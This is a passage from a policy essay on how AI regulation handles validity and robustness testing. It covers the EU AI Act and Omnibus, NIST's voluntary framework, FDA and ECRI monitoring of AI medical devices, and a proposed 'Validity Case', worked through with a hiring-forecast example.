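They propose keeping general standards for shared principles and terms, and adding field-specific standards that identify risks and guide the choice of tests. A shared repository would hold benchmarks and methods. Providers could propose new methods there and report what they had learned, so the guidance would go out of date more slowly than a fixed standard. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) addresses a related problem, the gap between the Act's legal terms and the language of machine learning research.

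There is a good case for setting the thresholds themselves in each sector. Radiologists know better than a general committee which scanners hospitals are about to buy and how dangerous a missed collapsed lung is. The Omnibus goes some way toward this by moving AI in machinery to that sector's own rules and letting the Commission limit the Act's duties for other products whose existing safety laws protect people at least as well.

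Much of the expertise in a sector belongs to the companies that sell the systems, so these companies would help to set their own pass marks. A general-purpose chatbot also fits no single sector. General rules could reduce both problems by requiring all providers to state the changes they will test for, the metric and the pass mark before testing, while letting each sector set a stricter minimum.

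### Voluntary guidance and medical devices in the United States

The United States has no comparable federal law, but its National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. Mukundan and colleagues explain that the framework makes validity and reliability a foundation of trustworthy AI, and that under MEASURE 2.5 organisations should demonstrate both before deployment.

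NIST's accompanying playbook is more detailed, treating shortcuts as a problem for validation and discussing stand-ins for qualities such as honesty and "hireability". It also recommends consulting experts in the field and responding when people use a system outside the conditions in which it was validated. It is more specific than Article 15 about what a score means. But a company can ignore the advice without penalty, or follow it and accept a poor result, because the framework sets no minimum.

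Medical devices are under stricter control, since many need authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before sale, but that authorisation gives limited assurance about performance afterwards. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that Marcus Schabacker, the head of the nonprofit ECRI, said on 18 November 2026 that the FDA had given it a contract to help develop a way of evaluating AI devices in real use. ECRI is looking for hospitals to help build the method, which should track performance over time. Schabacker gave no timetable, contract value or hospital names, and the details come from his remarks alone. The method has yet to be developed, and no device has to pass it.

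ECRI has also extended its network for reporting problems with medical devices to AI, and has begun to receive reports. Reports of single incidents are a poor way to detect gradual drift. If a program used to miss 5% of cancers and now misses 8%, a hospital with 100 cancers a year would see about three more misses, each of which would look like an ordinary mistake. Across 20 such hospitals, the yearly total would rise from about 100 to 160, an increase far too large to be chance. To detect the drift, someone has to count both the misses and the cancers.

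Schabacker also questioned how useful human checks are. A hospital can require a clinician to look at every X-ray an AI has read, but it won't know how often a quick look catches a serious error unless it audits the reviewers. It should also decide beforehand who may override a device, suspend it, and put it back into use.

### The Validity Case

An accurate system can still do harm if an institution reads too much into its output. To prevent this, Mukundan and colleagues propose a Validity Case, in which the institution would state the claim it draws from an output, the evidence for the claim, and the limits within which the claim holds. The institution would also commit to a response if the evidence fails, which could be to narrow the use, gather more evidence, withdraw the claim, or review the decisions it affected. Their legal argument extends the principles of *Puttaswamy*, a 2017 privacy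 judgment of India's Supreme Court, from the collection of information to the conclusions that institutions draw from it.

One example is a hiring program that predicts how long people will stay in a job. An employer sees a low forecast for an applicant, takes it as a sign of poor diligence, and rejects the application. The forecast may be accurate, but how long people stay also depends on working conditions and on what other jobs they can get.

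Their formula for omitted information shows how large the mistake can be. Suppose an employer gives good shifts to 80% of its recruits from well-known universities and to 30% of the others. Good shifts make people stay 10 months longer. Among people with equally good shifts, those from well-known universities stay one month longer. If the records leave out shifts, a model will estimate:

apparent effect of the university = 1 + 10 × (0.80 − 0.30) = 6 months

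Five of the six months come from the employer's decisions about shifts, so they aren't evidence of anyone's diligence. The forecast also depends on those decisions. If the employer starts giving everyone good shifts, the true difference will shrink to one month, and the model will underrate applicants from other universities. A Validity Case for this program might contain the following.

| Part | What the employer writes |
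|---|---|
| Claim | Applicants with a low forecast are more likely than others to leave within a year |
| Evidence | A comparison of forecasts with how long later recruits stayed, by site, shift and group |
| Limits | No outcomes for rejected applicants, no evidence about diligence, and no validity if shifts or pay change |
| If the evidence fails | Stop using the forecast and reconsider the applicants it affected |

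This claim could help the employer plan how many people to recruit, but it doesn't justify describing an applicant as lazy. Replacing the program with interviews wouldn't solve the problem, because interviews also need evidence of validity.

The Validity Case is a document, so it depends on the independent review that Mukundan and colleagues also propose. Without that review, an employer could write a modest claim and still treat the score as a measure of character. The AI Act goes further for one kind of inference by banning systems that infer emotions from biometric data in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons, partly because of doubts about the science.

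### Which failures would the rules catch?

A rule is likely to catch a fault if it requires someone to run a test that the system could fail and to act on the result. Many current duties require less. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a compliance checklist, includes yes-or-no questions about whether the provider has documented a system's accuracy and whether it has completed and recorded robustness tests. The provider could answer "yes" to both even if the system's results were poor.

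The rules cover distribution shift best on paper, because Article 15 requires consistent performance and Article 72 requires providers to collect the data to check it. Under such rules, Epic would have had to collect results on its sepsis model from hospitals, and might have found the low AUC at Michigan before outside researchers did. But without an agreed threshold, a provider could argue that an AUC of 0.63 was still "appropriate". It might also try to comply by monitoring only input statistics, which cannot detect when the correct answer for a given input has changed.

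The Act covers misuse less completely. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist unauthorised outsiders who exploit their weaknesses. It does not clearly cover a paying customer who asks a chatbot for help with fraud, and an ordinary chatbot is usually not a high-risk system. Separate rules require developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to do adversarial testing.

The Omnibus added a narrower rule that comes closer to a real test. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers other systems if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. The European Union considers safeguards adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such output or make it sufficiently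 unlikely, even when users foreseeably try to get around them. A provider would need something like an attack success rate to demonstrate this, but the law sets no maximum rate.

The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to look for and correct biases that could endanger people, harm their fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The Omnibus makes checking easier by letting providers process sensitive information, such as ethnic origin, when other data is not enough, under strict conditions that include deleting it afterwards. Deployers may do the same, but this provision does not require them to. An employer could therefore rely on the provider's results without testing the program on its own applicants, and miss a gap like the skin model's in Colombia. The bias rules also do not specify a fairness measure, so a provider could choose one that its system passes.

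A rule that only requires documentation can still expose a bias. Article 10 of the Act requires providers to address their assumptions about what their data measure. Under that rule, the maker of the health care program that predicted costs would have had to record that it was using cost to represent need. A reviewer who knew that Black patients received less care for the same illness could then have objected before any hospital used the program.
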